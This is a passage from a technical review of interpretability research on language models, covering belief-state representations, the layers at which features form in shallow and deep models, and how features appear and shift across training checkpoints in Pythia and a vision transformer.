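In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined the two lines of work. They prompted six open language models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models had to infer both the rules of the process and its current state. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

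The researchers fitted linear probes to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested them on the other 4,000. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83 and 99 per cent of the variance in the ideal belief states. Probes fitted to shuffled or random belief states failed. For Mess3, where beliefs and next-token probabilities are equivalent, the activations contained no more information about beliefs than about next-token probabilities, as the theory requires. For the other processes, the activations contained more information about beliefs.

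Changing an activation within the belief subspace preserved good predictions if the new value represented the appropriate belief, but made them much worse if it represented an unrelated one. Compared with the regressions in the small transformers, these interventions are better evidence that a model uses its belief states.

It is harder to predict which layers will represent belief states. Probe accuracy became high in early to middle layers and stayed high afterwards, even for processes in which different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. This is consistent with the result for the two random bits and their comparison, because under the theory a network can discard such distinctions but doesn't have to. So we can't expect belief states to vanish from the late layers of a large model.

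The models also predicted less accurately than an ideal observer would. On the four example processes, Qwen3.5-9B's final predictions were about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters, although its intermediate activations usually contained enough information for better predictions. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, sometimes did no better than a predictor that uses only the last letter.

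### When nobody knows the hidden states

In this experiment, the researchers knew the hidden process and could calculate the correct answer. Nobody knows the hidden states for ordinary text. As Shai and colleagues noted in 2024, any sequence of tokens can be described as the output of a hidden Markov process with infinitely many states and rules that change over time. The claim that language models represent belief states is therefore hard to test until someone specifies which states. The full simplex for natural language would also have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. Factoring is one way to do this, but the parts of natural text are unlikely to be exactly independent.

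In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B without assuming any particular states. He grouped dictionary entries at layer 20 whose directions lie close to a common subspace, then fitted triangles and tetrahedra to each group's activations on web text. The method found all five known processes in artificial data, though it explained only 61 per cent of the variance on average. In Gemma, it found 13 candidates.

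A group of entries can look like a triangle without representing a mixture of three possibilities, for example if each entry responds to a different type of text. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the triangle or tetrahedron predicted the next token better than the best single entry did. Five of the 13 candidates passed, either for positions near the corners or in the interior.

Only one of the five also scored high when he steered the model towards particular corners. It scored 0.42, compared with up to 0.36 for randomly formed groups. Its corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person, but the second-person corner was not reliably identifiable in the text. It passed the prediction test only near the corners. A belief state should be most useful in the interior, where the model is uncertain, but there the best single entry predicted better than the position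 in the triangle.

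## Shallow and deep language models: at which layer features form

Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in its first two layers, while Llama-3.1-8B adds months just past the middle of the network. To find out whether a general rule governs where features form, several groups have compared layers across many inputs and in models with different numbers of layers.

### Words, meanings and predictions

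A common description divides the layers of a language model into stages. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied how models respond when researchers delete layers or swap them, and proposed four stages:

1. *Detokenization.* The first layers combine pieces of words into representations of whole words and names.
2. *Feature engineering.* The next layers build features that depend on context. Probes become more accurate, but the model makes little progress towards predicting the next token.
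3. *Prediction ensembling.* Many components together turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. *Residual sharpening.* The last layers remove features that only add noise to the prediction.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the first stage as a core process in language models. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this stage for English words in Llama2-7B to two steps in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, and the MLP combines this signal with the last piece's embedding.

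*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model represents a pattern separately from the words that form it. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such patterns from what each layer of Qwen3-8B adds to the residual stream, then tested it on sequences that shared no words with the training data. It worked best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. Because the classifier used each layer's contribution instead of the accumulated residual stream, the result shows which layers add this information, not only where it is available.

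Middle layers also do best when researchers reuse a model's activations for other purposes. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several models on a collection of text tasks and found that an intermediate layer, often near the middle, beat the last one in nearly every task. The same was true of Mamba, a language model without attention. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises a study of multilingual models in which the representations of different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the model, then less alike. This suggests that the first and last layers process particular languages and the layers between them process meaning.

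*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares the representations that a model can put into words to the "global workspace" of neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the comparison by describing the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache locate the model's workspace "within a band of intermediate layers". They wrote this commentary after several rounds of discussion with Anthropic during the study.

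This evidence describes where features are but doesn't explain why they are there. Lad and colleagues recognise the feature-engineering stage partly by the rise in probe accuracy, so it would be circular to say that a feature forms in the middle because that is where feature engineering happens. The stages also don't determine how many layers each one takes. The experiments suggest that exact position often matters little, because models tolerate losing a single layer or swapping two neighbouring layers everywhere except near the beginning and the end.

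### What each layer of Llama 3.1 adds

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on maths word problems and compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the running vector it changes. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model's 80 layers, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The updates from attention shrank the most.

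They also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the running vector. If features are orthogonal, zero means the layer wrote something new, a negative value means it erased something, and a positive value means it strengthened something already there. After a short phase of strengthening, the layers in the first half mostly erased. Near the middle, about where the updates shrank, the layers switched to strengthening. The measure is crude because features in superposition are not orthogonal, and because if a layer erases one feature and writes another at a right angle to it, the cosine reflects only the erasure.

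A more direct test was to skip one layer and see which later layers changed. Suppose a later layer normally adds the update Δ, but adds Δ′ after the skip. Its dependence on the skipped layer is

‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

The researchers recorded the highest value over all tokens and prompts to avoid missing a dependence that matters only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later updates. The effect on later updates was much smaller for layers in the second half, although skipping them changed the model's output about as much as skipping earlier layers did. The late layers therefore contribute to the prediction without depending much on one another.

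In another version of the test, the researchers skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect only on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The information these second-half layers add at one token is therefore of little use for later tokens.

Finally, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to the running vector after each layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions started to approach the final one about halfway through the layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines its prediction for the current token.

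Other Llama 3.1 models gave similar results, as did Qwen 3 8B and 14B, though less clearly. But the early layers of Qwen 3 32B seemed to work independently of one another, and the model began to combine information across tokens only at about layer 40 of 64.

Two cases from earlier sections also show that the second half of a model can do more than refine a prediction. In its second half, Llama-3.1-8B adds months and then converts the sum to a month. Late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku represent the information needed to determine whether the next word fits on the line. Measurements averaged over many computations can easily miss a few such sequences of steps.

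### Deeper models stretch the same computation

Csordás and colleagues asked whether a deeper model uses its extra layers to form new features or forms the same features over more layers. They compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's activations from the smaller model's.

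The best matches were between layers at the same *relative* depth, so layer 14 of the 28-layer model corresponded to about layer 24 of the 48-layer model. If the larger model had done the same work as the smaller one in its first 28 layers and new work in the other 20, layer 14 would have matched layer 14, and the last 20 layers would have been hard to predict. A feature's layer number therefore depends on how many layers the model has.

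The comparison used only one pair of models from one family. It also can't locate features very precisely, because the running vectors of neighbouring layers are nearly parallel and the prediction error mostly reflects the features that account for most of the vector's length. A weak feature could form at a different relative depth in the two models without changing the result much.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They defined *effective depth* as the layer where the average cosine between updates and the running vector changes from negative to positive, which is roughly where the updates switch from erasing to strengthening. The table shows this layer, with its relative depth in brackets, for the instruction-tuned models on three tests: HellaSwag (everyday language),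 GSM8K (primary-school maths) and AIME24 (competition maths).

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 20 (0.75) | 19 (0.71) |
| 7B | 28 | 17 (0.64) | 20 (0.75) | 18 (0.68) |
| 14B | 48 | 27 (0.58) | 32 (0.69) | 30 (0.65) |
| 32B | 64 | 43 (0.69) | 46 (0.73) | 43 (0.69) |

The first two models have very different numbers of parameters but the same number of layers, and the change occurs at nearly the same layer in both. In the 64-layer model, it occurs more than 20 layers later, at a similar relative depth.

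Other definitions of effective depth give different answers. If effective depth is the layer where the logit lens first agrees reasonably well with the model's top five predictions, the relative depth is between 0.86 and 0.97. Under a third definition, also based on the logit lens, one small model's effective depth was layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so the comparison between models is more informative than the exact position of the boundary.

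Stretching probably doesn't apply to the whole network. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the first and last layers of Pythia models make large changes of similar size in shallow and deep models, while the layers between them make smaller changes in deeper models. Deeper models may therefore still assemble words from tokens in the first few layers, even if features in the middle move to later ones. Repeating Busigin and Pinter's experiment on models of different depths from one family could test this.

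### Harder problems do not use more layers

A model can use the result of one step only in a later layer than the one that computed it. One would therefore expect problems with more steps to use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by calculating a *depth score*, the average layer index weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

d = Σ l e_l / Σ e_l

They measured a layer's importance by how much skipping it affected later tokens. The score did not increase with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in questions that chain several facts together.

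Another experiment replaced a token's running vector at one layer with an average vector that carried no information about that token. This shows up to which layer the model needs the token. For a sum with several steps, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of its layers, and none of them after that. If it had worked through the steps in order, it would have needed the numbers for later steps in later layers.

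In Hu and colleagues' table, effective depth also does not increase steadily with difficulty. All four models had a greater effective depth on primary-school maths than on everyday language, but in none of them did it increase further on competition maths. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth either. A model can also get more steps by writing out an intermediate result, which it then reads back in as text and processes again from the first layer.

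However, the depth score could miss small changes. If an extra step shifted a tenth of the total importance five layers later, the score would rise by only half a layer. With 20 questions for each number of steps, this difference would be hard to detect. The result therefore counts against a large shift of the whole computation to later layers, but not against a short chain of features in a few adjacent layers.

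What a network learns to predict also affects how it uses its layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic problems, and these did use more layers for later steps. The effect was clearer in a design that reuses the same weights at several depths. It was also clearer in models trained to predict only the answers, possibly because trying to predict the questions, which are unpredictable, uses part of a model's capacity. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on arithmetic made little difference. The evidence comes from examining a few examples by hand, but it suggests that the fixed use of layers in large models is not an unavoidable result of the transformer's design.

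### Many layers, one average

Deeper models predict better, which needs explaining if their extra layers don't compute anything new. Liu and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. In *compositional assembly*, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before it. In *procedural assembly*, each layer moves the activations a small step along a smooth path, and the steps are smaller in deeper models. In *ensemble averaging*, many layers compute noisy versions of the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

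In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the running vector by almost 90 degrees, while most layers between them turned it by roughly 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The exceptions, whose vectors hardly changed in the middle layers, were mostly the first tokens of documents. Under compositional assembly, the vectors for simple inputs should instead stop changing early and those for difficult inputs late. The average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so deeper models make more changes, but smaller ones.

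To separate the other two possibilities, the researchers worked out how the error should shrink with the number of layers, ℓ:

- Under averaging, each layer contributes an error of size about 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it shrinks as 1/ℓ.
- On a smooth path, each step misses by about 1/ℓ². Independent errors then add up to 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss shrinks as 1/ℓ³.

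Doubling the number of layers should therefore halve the depth-related part of the loss under averaging, but divide it by eight on a smooth path. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

L = c_m/m^α + c_ℓ/ℓ^β + c_D/D^γ + L₀

to about 200 models, where m is the width of the network, D the amount of training data and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. They estimated β at 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the prediction for averaging.

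Small networks learned to imitate a network with 128 layers. As expected, β was close to 1 when the larger network applied a different random transformation in each layer, and rose to 3 with enough training when it applied the same one throughout, which produces a smooth path. But even in that case, β stayed near 1 for much longer if the target predictions were sharply peaked, because training was slower. The estimate of β for language models therefore doesn't rule out a smooth path by itself. Better evidence against one is that neighbouring layers in language models make updates in largely unrelated directions.

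Averaging among similar layers is compatible with different groups of layers doing different jobs. The researchers gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name so that the model failed, then restored one activation at a time from the uncorrupted run. Restoring activations in two separate groups of layers brought back the answer "Seattle". The earlier group retrieved information about the landmark, and the later one extracted the city at the word "downtown". Within each group, the effect fluctuated from layer to layer, which suggests that the knowledge is spread over several layers. If so, the order of the groups matters more than the order of the layers within a group.

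### When an intermediate answer comes too late

The order in which features form can matter for two-step questions. To complete "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a model could first identify France and then look up its capital. If it identifies France only in a late layer, the layers that could have supplied the capital may have already run.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) tested this idea on questions that models had answered incorrectly. Its method, *back-patching*, copies a token's activation from a later layer, inserts it at an earlier layer of the same token, and runs the model onward from there, so the activation goes through the layers in between a second time. For some questions, this produced the correct answer.

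In Llama models, back-patching worked more often at the last token of the prompt than at the token where the model resolves the first step. In Llama 2 13B, the activations that helped most at the last token came from the upper layers. Biran and colleagues suggest that moving them back to earlier layers gives the model more layers in which to carry out the second step.

These successes are evidence that the layer at which a feature appears can affect whether the model can use it. They do not show whether the model needs more layers after that point or particular ones. The model might be able to look up the capital only in certain layers that store facts, or any layers might work if enough of them remained. Running the last third of the model twice could distinguish these explanations. If this helped as much as back-patching, the problem would be the number of remaining layers. If only a return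 to earlier layers helped, the model would depend on what those layers store.

Later experiments by Csordás and colleagues seem to contradict the earlier result, since models did not use more layers for questions with more steps. The two results are consistent if models perform each lookup in roughly fixed layers. A model that cannot move its second lookup to a later layer would fail when it finds the first answer too late, and it would not use more layers for longer questions. It would also have to solve many longer questions in some other way, such as by recalling a direct association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris.

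### One concept at several depths

It may also be a mistake to look for a single layer where a feature forms. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts, including negation, credibility and the order of events, through 35 models. For each concept, he compared activations on two sets of texts, A and B, that differ in that concept. At each layer he calculated the separation

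S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(½(V_A + V_B))

where μ is the average activation for a set and V is the total variance within it. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation for the order of events peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12 of 24. Henry calls the region around each peak a *Concept Allocation Zone* and found an average of 2.20 zones per concept and model.

If the same feature became stronger twice, its direction should be similar at both peaks. In 34 cases with more than one peak, the average cosine between the shallow and deep directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two directions are related but far from identical. The model may represent two features that people call by the same word, or one feature whose direction gradually rotates from layer to layer, but Henry's data are not enough to tell which.

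The shallow feature may respond to particular words and the deep one to meaning in context. Henry predicted that, if so, the shallow direction would be more similar than the deep one to the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility. But both directions were almost orthogonal to those embeddings.

The evidence for separate zones is tentative. The zones cover every layer by definition, so each concept has at least one, and the total depends on the minimum height at which a peak is counted. In GPT-2 XL, lowering this minimum from 10 to 0.5 per cent of the maximum separation increased the total for seven concepts from seven to ten. The August 2026 version also corrected the average of 3.4 zones given in the May version. None of the seven predictions Henry made beforehand held up.

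The corrections also show how much a feature's apparent layer depends on the texts. In the May version, credibility was most separable at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. With a rebuilt set of texts, it was most separable at layer 45. In four other models, the peaks moved by a median of about 9 per cent of the model's depth when texts from 14 language models replaced those written by a single model.

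Henry also asked whether concepts appear in the same order in different models. They did not when he located each concept at its highest-scoring zone (median rank correlation 0.05), but the correlation was 0.43 when he used the tallest peak instead. It is also unclear whether the peaks matter for behaviour. In a test on next-token predictions, removing a concept's direction at its peak had no more effect than removing it at comparable layers elsewhere.

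### Between inputs and users

A feature cannot form before its inputs are available. Sometimes it forms soon afterwards, as words do in Llama2-7B and month sums do in Llama-3.1-8B.

The linear maps between the Qwen models show that, in most of the network, features in the deeper model seem to form later than they have to. If features always formed as soon as possible, the number of necessary steps would determine the layer, and a feature that needs ten layers would form at layer 10 in both a model with 28 layers and one with 64. The need for inputs may therefore determine the layer only for features that form near the beginning.

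A feature must also form before the layers that use it. In a model with L layers, only the L − l layers after layer l can use what layer l writes, whether at the same token or at later ones. Training should therefore favour forming features early if they are useful throughout the following text, while features that matter only for the next token can form late. This fits the finding that the second half of Llama's layers has little effect on later tokens, and the absence of belief states from the last layer of the small transformer. It also fits a workspace in intermediate layers, where context is already available and later layers can still use the result.

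A feature must form before the components that use it, but this sets only the latest layer at which it can form. If a feature needs five layers before it and five after it, it could form in any of about 18 layers in a 28-layer model, or about 54 in a 64-layer model. Something else must determine which of these layers it forms in.

The two requirements could still affect which features form earlier. A test would be to train one model on texts where a property matters only for the next word, and a second model on texts where the same property matters for many later words. If features form earlier when later words depend on them, the property should become readable at an earlier layer in the second model.

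### Shrinking updates

Csordás and colleagues mention another possible cause. Each layer adds to the running vector, which therefore tends to get longer. At the start of training, all layers produce updates of similar length, so a late update changes the direction of the running vector less than an early one does. Larger weights in late layers could compensate, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Late layers might then be too weak to form many new features.

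This explanation accounts for a gradual weakening of late updates, but not for the sharp drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. In a simple model where every layer adds an update of length one at a right angle to everything before it, the running vector has length √l after l layers, and the next update turns it by an angle whose tangent is 1/√l. That angle is 27 degrees after 4 layers, 14 after 16 and 7 after 64.

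The angle in this model also depends only on how many layers came before. The change from erasing to strengthening should therefore occur at a similar layer number in all the Qwen models, but it moves from layer 16 or 17 to layer 43. Doubling the number of layers should reduce the average angle by only about 30 per cent, but Liu and colleagues found that the angle roughly halves.

Qwen 3 14B is further evidence against this explanation. Its late updates shrink much less than Llama's, yet skipping its late layers still has little effect on later tokens. Later tokens can therefore rely mostly on the early half of a model's layers even when its late updates are not weak. A cleaner experiment would train the same network with different amounts of weight decay and compare the layers at which its features form.

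### Interchangeable layers

The remaining explanation is that the exact layer often makes no difference. If several neighbouring layers perform nearly the same function, a feature can form in any of them, or partly in each. This would explain why models still work when middle layers are skipped or swapped. It may also explain why many crosscoder features have substantial weight at most layers.

The first and last layers are harder to remove than those in between, so layers are not interchangeable throughout the network. Redundancy also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its MMLU score, a measure of general knowledge, but harmed its maths. Zhang and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 12B, removing attention heads that seemed to combine information reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, while removing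 heads that mainly preserved information reduced it least.

The functional groups that Liu and colleagues describe allow for both order and redundancy, and they suggest why relative depth might stay constant. Suppose a network must perform two functions in succession, with ℓ₁ layers for the first and ℓ₂ for the second. If averaging reduces the error within each group, the total error is

a₁/ℓ₁ + a₂/ℓ₂

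where a₁ and a₂ measure how difficult the functions are. For a fixed total number of layers, the error is smallest when ℓ₁/ℓ₂ = √(a₁/a₂). If a₁ is four times a₂, the first group should take up two-thirds of the layers, which is about 19 of 28, 32 of 48 or 43 of 64. The factor of four is arbitrary, but any fixed ratio puts the boundary at a constant relative depth.

This calculation goes beyond what Liu and colleagues tested, and it assumes that training finds the best division. It also leaves out any function that needs only one layer, such as assembling words in Llama2-7B. But it would explain why features form in a similar order in shallow and deep models, though at different layer numbers.

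It also predicts that two networks that differ only in their random initial weights should form a given feature in the same group of layers, but not necessarily in the same layer of that group.

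## Training checkpoints: when features appear and how they move between layers

A finished model shows where its features are, but not whether they formed there. To follow a feature's history, researchers compare *checkpoints*, copies of a model's weights that its developers save at intervals during training.

### Following features through a vision transformer

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer vision transformer for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the network uses it to classify the image. For many combinations of epoch and layer, the researchers trained a separate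 sparse autoencoder on the CLS token's activations.

Each autoencoder numbers its 960 entries in its own way, so the researchers had to work out which entries represent the same feature. They recorded how strongly each entry activates on 50,000 test images and compared these records by rank correlation, which is 1 if two entries put the images in the same order. For a feature found at one epoch and layer, they calculated two scores at every other epoch and layer:

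- They applied the original autoencoder to the new activations and compared the entry's new record with its old one. This score is high if the feature has kept its direction.
- They compared the entry with every entry of the autoencoder trained at the new location and took the best match. This score can be high even if the feature's direction has changed, but only if the new autoencoder also found the feature.

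They kept the larger of the two, which gives each feature a grid of scores S over epochs and layers. They then discarded every score below half of the grid's highest, ignoring the feature's match with itself. The feature's centre at epoch t is a weighted average of the layers l that remain:

m_t = Σ_l l e^(S_l,t) / Σ_l e^(S_l,t)

A feature's *drift* is its average centre over the last 5 per cent of the epochs in which it is active, minus its average centre over the first 5 per cent. A feature counts as migratory if it drifts by more than one layer and is not spread widely across layers. A feature counts as stable if it drifts by less than half a layer and has at least 70 per cent of its weighted presence within one layer of its main layer.

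For every epoch and layer sampled, at most 4 per cent of features migrated to deeper layers. Migration to earlier layers was more common, especially in the first part of training, and the largest average shift was about 2.5 layers towards the input. Features from epoch 1 mostly moved from around layers 3–5 to layers 1–3. Deep layers stabilised sooner and more completely than early layers.

### Forming earlier, spreading or fading

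The formula gives the best layer only slightly more weight than the others. A score of 0.8 gets only 1.5 times the weight of a score of 0.4, so the centre is close to a plain average of the layers where the feature is detectable. Suppose a feature is detectable only at layer 8 for half of training, and equally detectable at layers 5 to 8 for the other half. Its centre moves from 8 to 6.5, and it counts as migratory even though it is still detectable at layer 8. One would expect this wider range in a residual stream if the feature starts to form at an earlier layer, because later layers keep what earlier ones write.

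The centre would also move towards earlier layers if later layers lost a feature. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025) reports that a text's language could be identified from activations throughout a language model early in training, but that this information later became concentrated in the lower layers. A negative drift therefore doesn't show that a feature began to form in an earlier layer. Finding the first layer where the feature is detectable would test this more directly.

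Järve and colleagues examined only the CLS token, so a feature will seem to migrate if attention starts to copy it from the patches to CLS at an earlier layer, even if the layer that computes it stays the same. They also trained only one network on each dataset, and they say that stronger claims would require several random seeds. Dictionaries can also vary with the seed.

### Slow early layers

Another possible explanation, which the researchers don't discuss, is that they trained the model using layer-wise learning-rate decay with a coefficient of 0.75. The learning rate scales how much the weights change at each step. The paper doesn't specify the direction of the decay. If it followed the usual convention, each layer's learning rate was 0.75 times that of the next layer, so the first of the 12 layers had about 4 per cent (0.75¹¹) of the last layer's rate.

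Early layers that learn this slowly can contribute little at first, so new features would have to form in the later layers. As the early layers caught up, they could compute the same features, which would then seem to move towards them. The deep layers would stabilise first because they learn faster. Both main results could come from the training recipe instead of a general tendency of transformers. This is an inference from the set-up, and the experiment doesn't test it.

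Earlier work found that layers stabilise in the opposite order. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018) cites a 2017 report by Raghu and colleagues that lower layers reach their final representations before higher ones.

Other networks also show movement towards earlier layers. *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) tracked probe performance across the layers of a multilingual model during training. The performance-weighted average layer dropped by up to 2.79 layers for grammatical relations between words and by 2.49 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This would be good independent evidence if the model trained all its layers at the same rate.

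The recipe also can't explain everything in the vision experiment. When Järve and colleagues used the same recipe on a smaller dataset with broader classes, the features that migrated towards earlier layers came mainly from later layers, whereas on ImageNet-1k they came mainly from early ones. A direct test would be to train the same network with equal learning rates across layers, then with the decay reversed. If features drifted deeper in the reversed version, the learning rates would be the main cause.

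### The first thousand steps of a language model

For language models, the most detailed evidence concerns when features appear within a single layer. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, studied the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with public checkpoints. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints, from the random initial weights to the final step, 143,000. For checkpoint θ, the crosscoder approximates the activation as

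a^θ(x) ≈ Σ_i f_i(x) w_i^θ + b^θ

The activation f_i(x) of feature i is the same for all checkpoints, but the vector w_i^θ can differ. Its length indicates how strong the feature is at that checkpoint, and a length near zero means the feature is absent. As a check, linear probes fitted for each feature at each checkpoint made larger errors where the vector was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length.

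Some features exist in the random initial network and then gradually decay. Most of the others start to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. Some appear abruptly and others grow slowly. Most last for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum of 66 per cent for a feature that forms at step 1,000, since 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step.

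Most features also change direction sharply around step 1,000, with their directions before and after nearly orthogonal. They then rotate more slowly and stay noticeably similar to their later directions. The researchers compared each direction only with itself at another checkpoint, so their results can't show whether the features moved relative to one another at step 1,000 or the whole activation space rotated. Comparing the features' Gram matrices before and after would distinguish the two possibilities.

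If most features form only after step 1,000, something else must explain the rapid drop in loss before then. Ge and colleagues found that the model first learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow it. Its predictions soon closely match these frequencies, and its loss approaches the lowest value achievable from them alone. They therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

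They also added up the dimensionalities of all the features, using the measure from *Toy Models of Superposition*. In Pythia-160M, the total first dropped, then rose to about 70 per cent of the available dimensions. They suggest that the initial features are compressed to make room for new ones. This figure depends partly on the crosscoder, since the total was lower for Pythia-6.9B, where the dictionary was smaller relative to the model.

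The turning point came at about the same step in two other Pythia-160M models with different random seeds and in a version of GPT-2. The researchers also trained a separate crosscoder for each layer of Pythia-160M. Most middle layers developed in the same way as layer 6, while most features in layers 0 and 1 existed from the start. New features don't obviously spread from one middle layer to the next, but the method could easily miss this because the checkpoints nearest the turning point are widely spaced (steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000) and separate crosscoders can't follow a feature between layers.

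*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer of a language model at each checkpoint, and matches features one-to-one between consecutive checkpoints. Also matching features between layers could show whether they move from one layer to another.

### From particular words to grammar

Ge and colleagues tested whether complex features form later by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which each feature was strongest. Complex features therefore tend to peak later, but timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

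The order is clearer for some types of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. To continue "A B … A" with "B", a model can use information about which token came before B. Induction features may therefore appear later because they depend on previous-token features, regardless of their complexity.

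The researchers also looked at which features help the model choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, appeared later, and several of these were the largest contributor at different points in training. Good performance at two checkpoints can therefore depend on different features. Removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's performance on this task, and keeping only those features largely preserved it.

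Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured this kind of change in Pythia-1B. At each of three checkpoints, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, then divided each effect by the sum of the three. A feature with scores of (0, 1, 0) affects this preference only at the second checkpoint.

The checkpoints came after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, or about steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The first two are on either side of Ge and colleagues' turning point. Features for particular words or fragments, such as "woman" or "-ans", mattered at the first checkpoint. Across the three checkpoints, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", scored 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82. The model already chose the right verb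 over 90 per cent of the time after 4 billion tokens, so the features it relied on kept changing after its accuracy had levelled off.

During the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages replaced many features specific to one language. Languages written in the Latin script shared the most features with each other. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation.

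Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and found the earliest ones harder to interpret. They studied only features that affect agreement, and only in each model's middle layer. Their results therefore don't show whether the early features for particular words disappeared or moved to an earlier layer.

### When the output matrix is not ready

A feature may also be present before the model can express it. If h is the last layer's activation and w is a token's output vector, the token's score changes between two checkpoints by

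Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

so it can change even if the activation doesn't. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these effects by fitting probes to activations and by combining activations from one checkpoint with the output matrix from another.

By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could classify the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly. The model's accuracy in choosing between two verb forms was still no better than chance, and output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints did no better. The model therefore represented some grammatical information before step 1,000, when most of Ge and colleagues' features started to form. This is compatible with their result because the probe used the last layer and their crosscoder a middle one, and because some features may have started to form earlier.

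He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the output vectors. In three Pythia models, these vectors changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. In Pythia-160M, probes could recognise all 35 WordNet categories tested, such as animals, by step 1,000. The arrangement of categories in output vectors may therefore begin very early in training, at least in Pythia. In OLMo-2-7B, the corresponding change came 1 to 3 per cent of the way through the first stage of training and was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

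To find out what sets this timing, the researchers trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. The output matrix's features typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The final losses were nearly the same. Halving the warmup period, during which the overall learning rate rises at the start of training, did not change the timing.

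The experiment used models of 31 million parameters, with only one run for each setting. It still supports the premise of the objection to the vision result, because it shows that the learning rate of one part of a network can determine when features develop there. It doesn't show that unequal learning rates make features move between layers.

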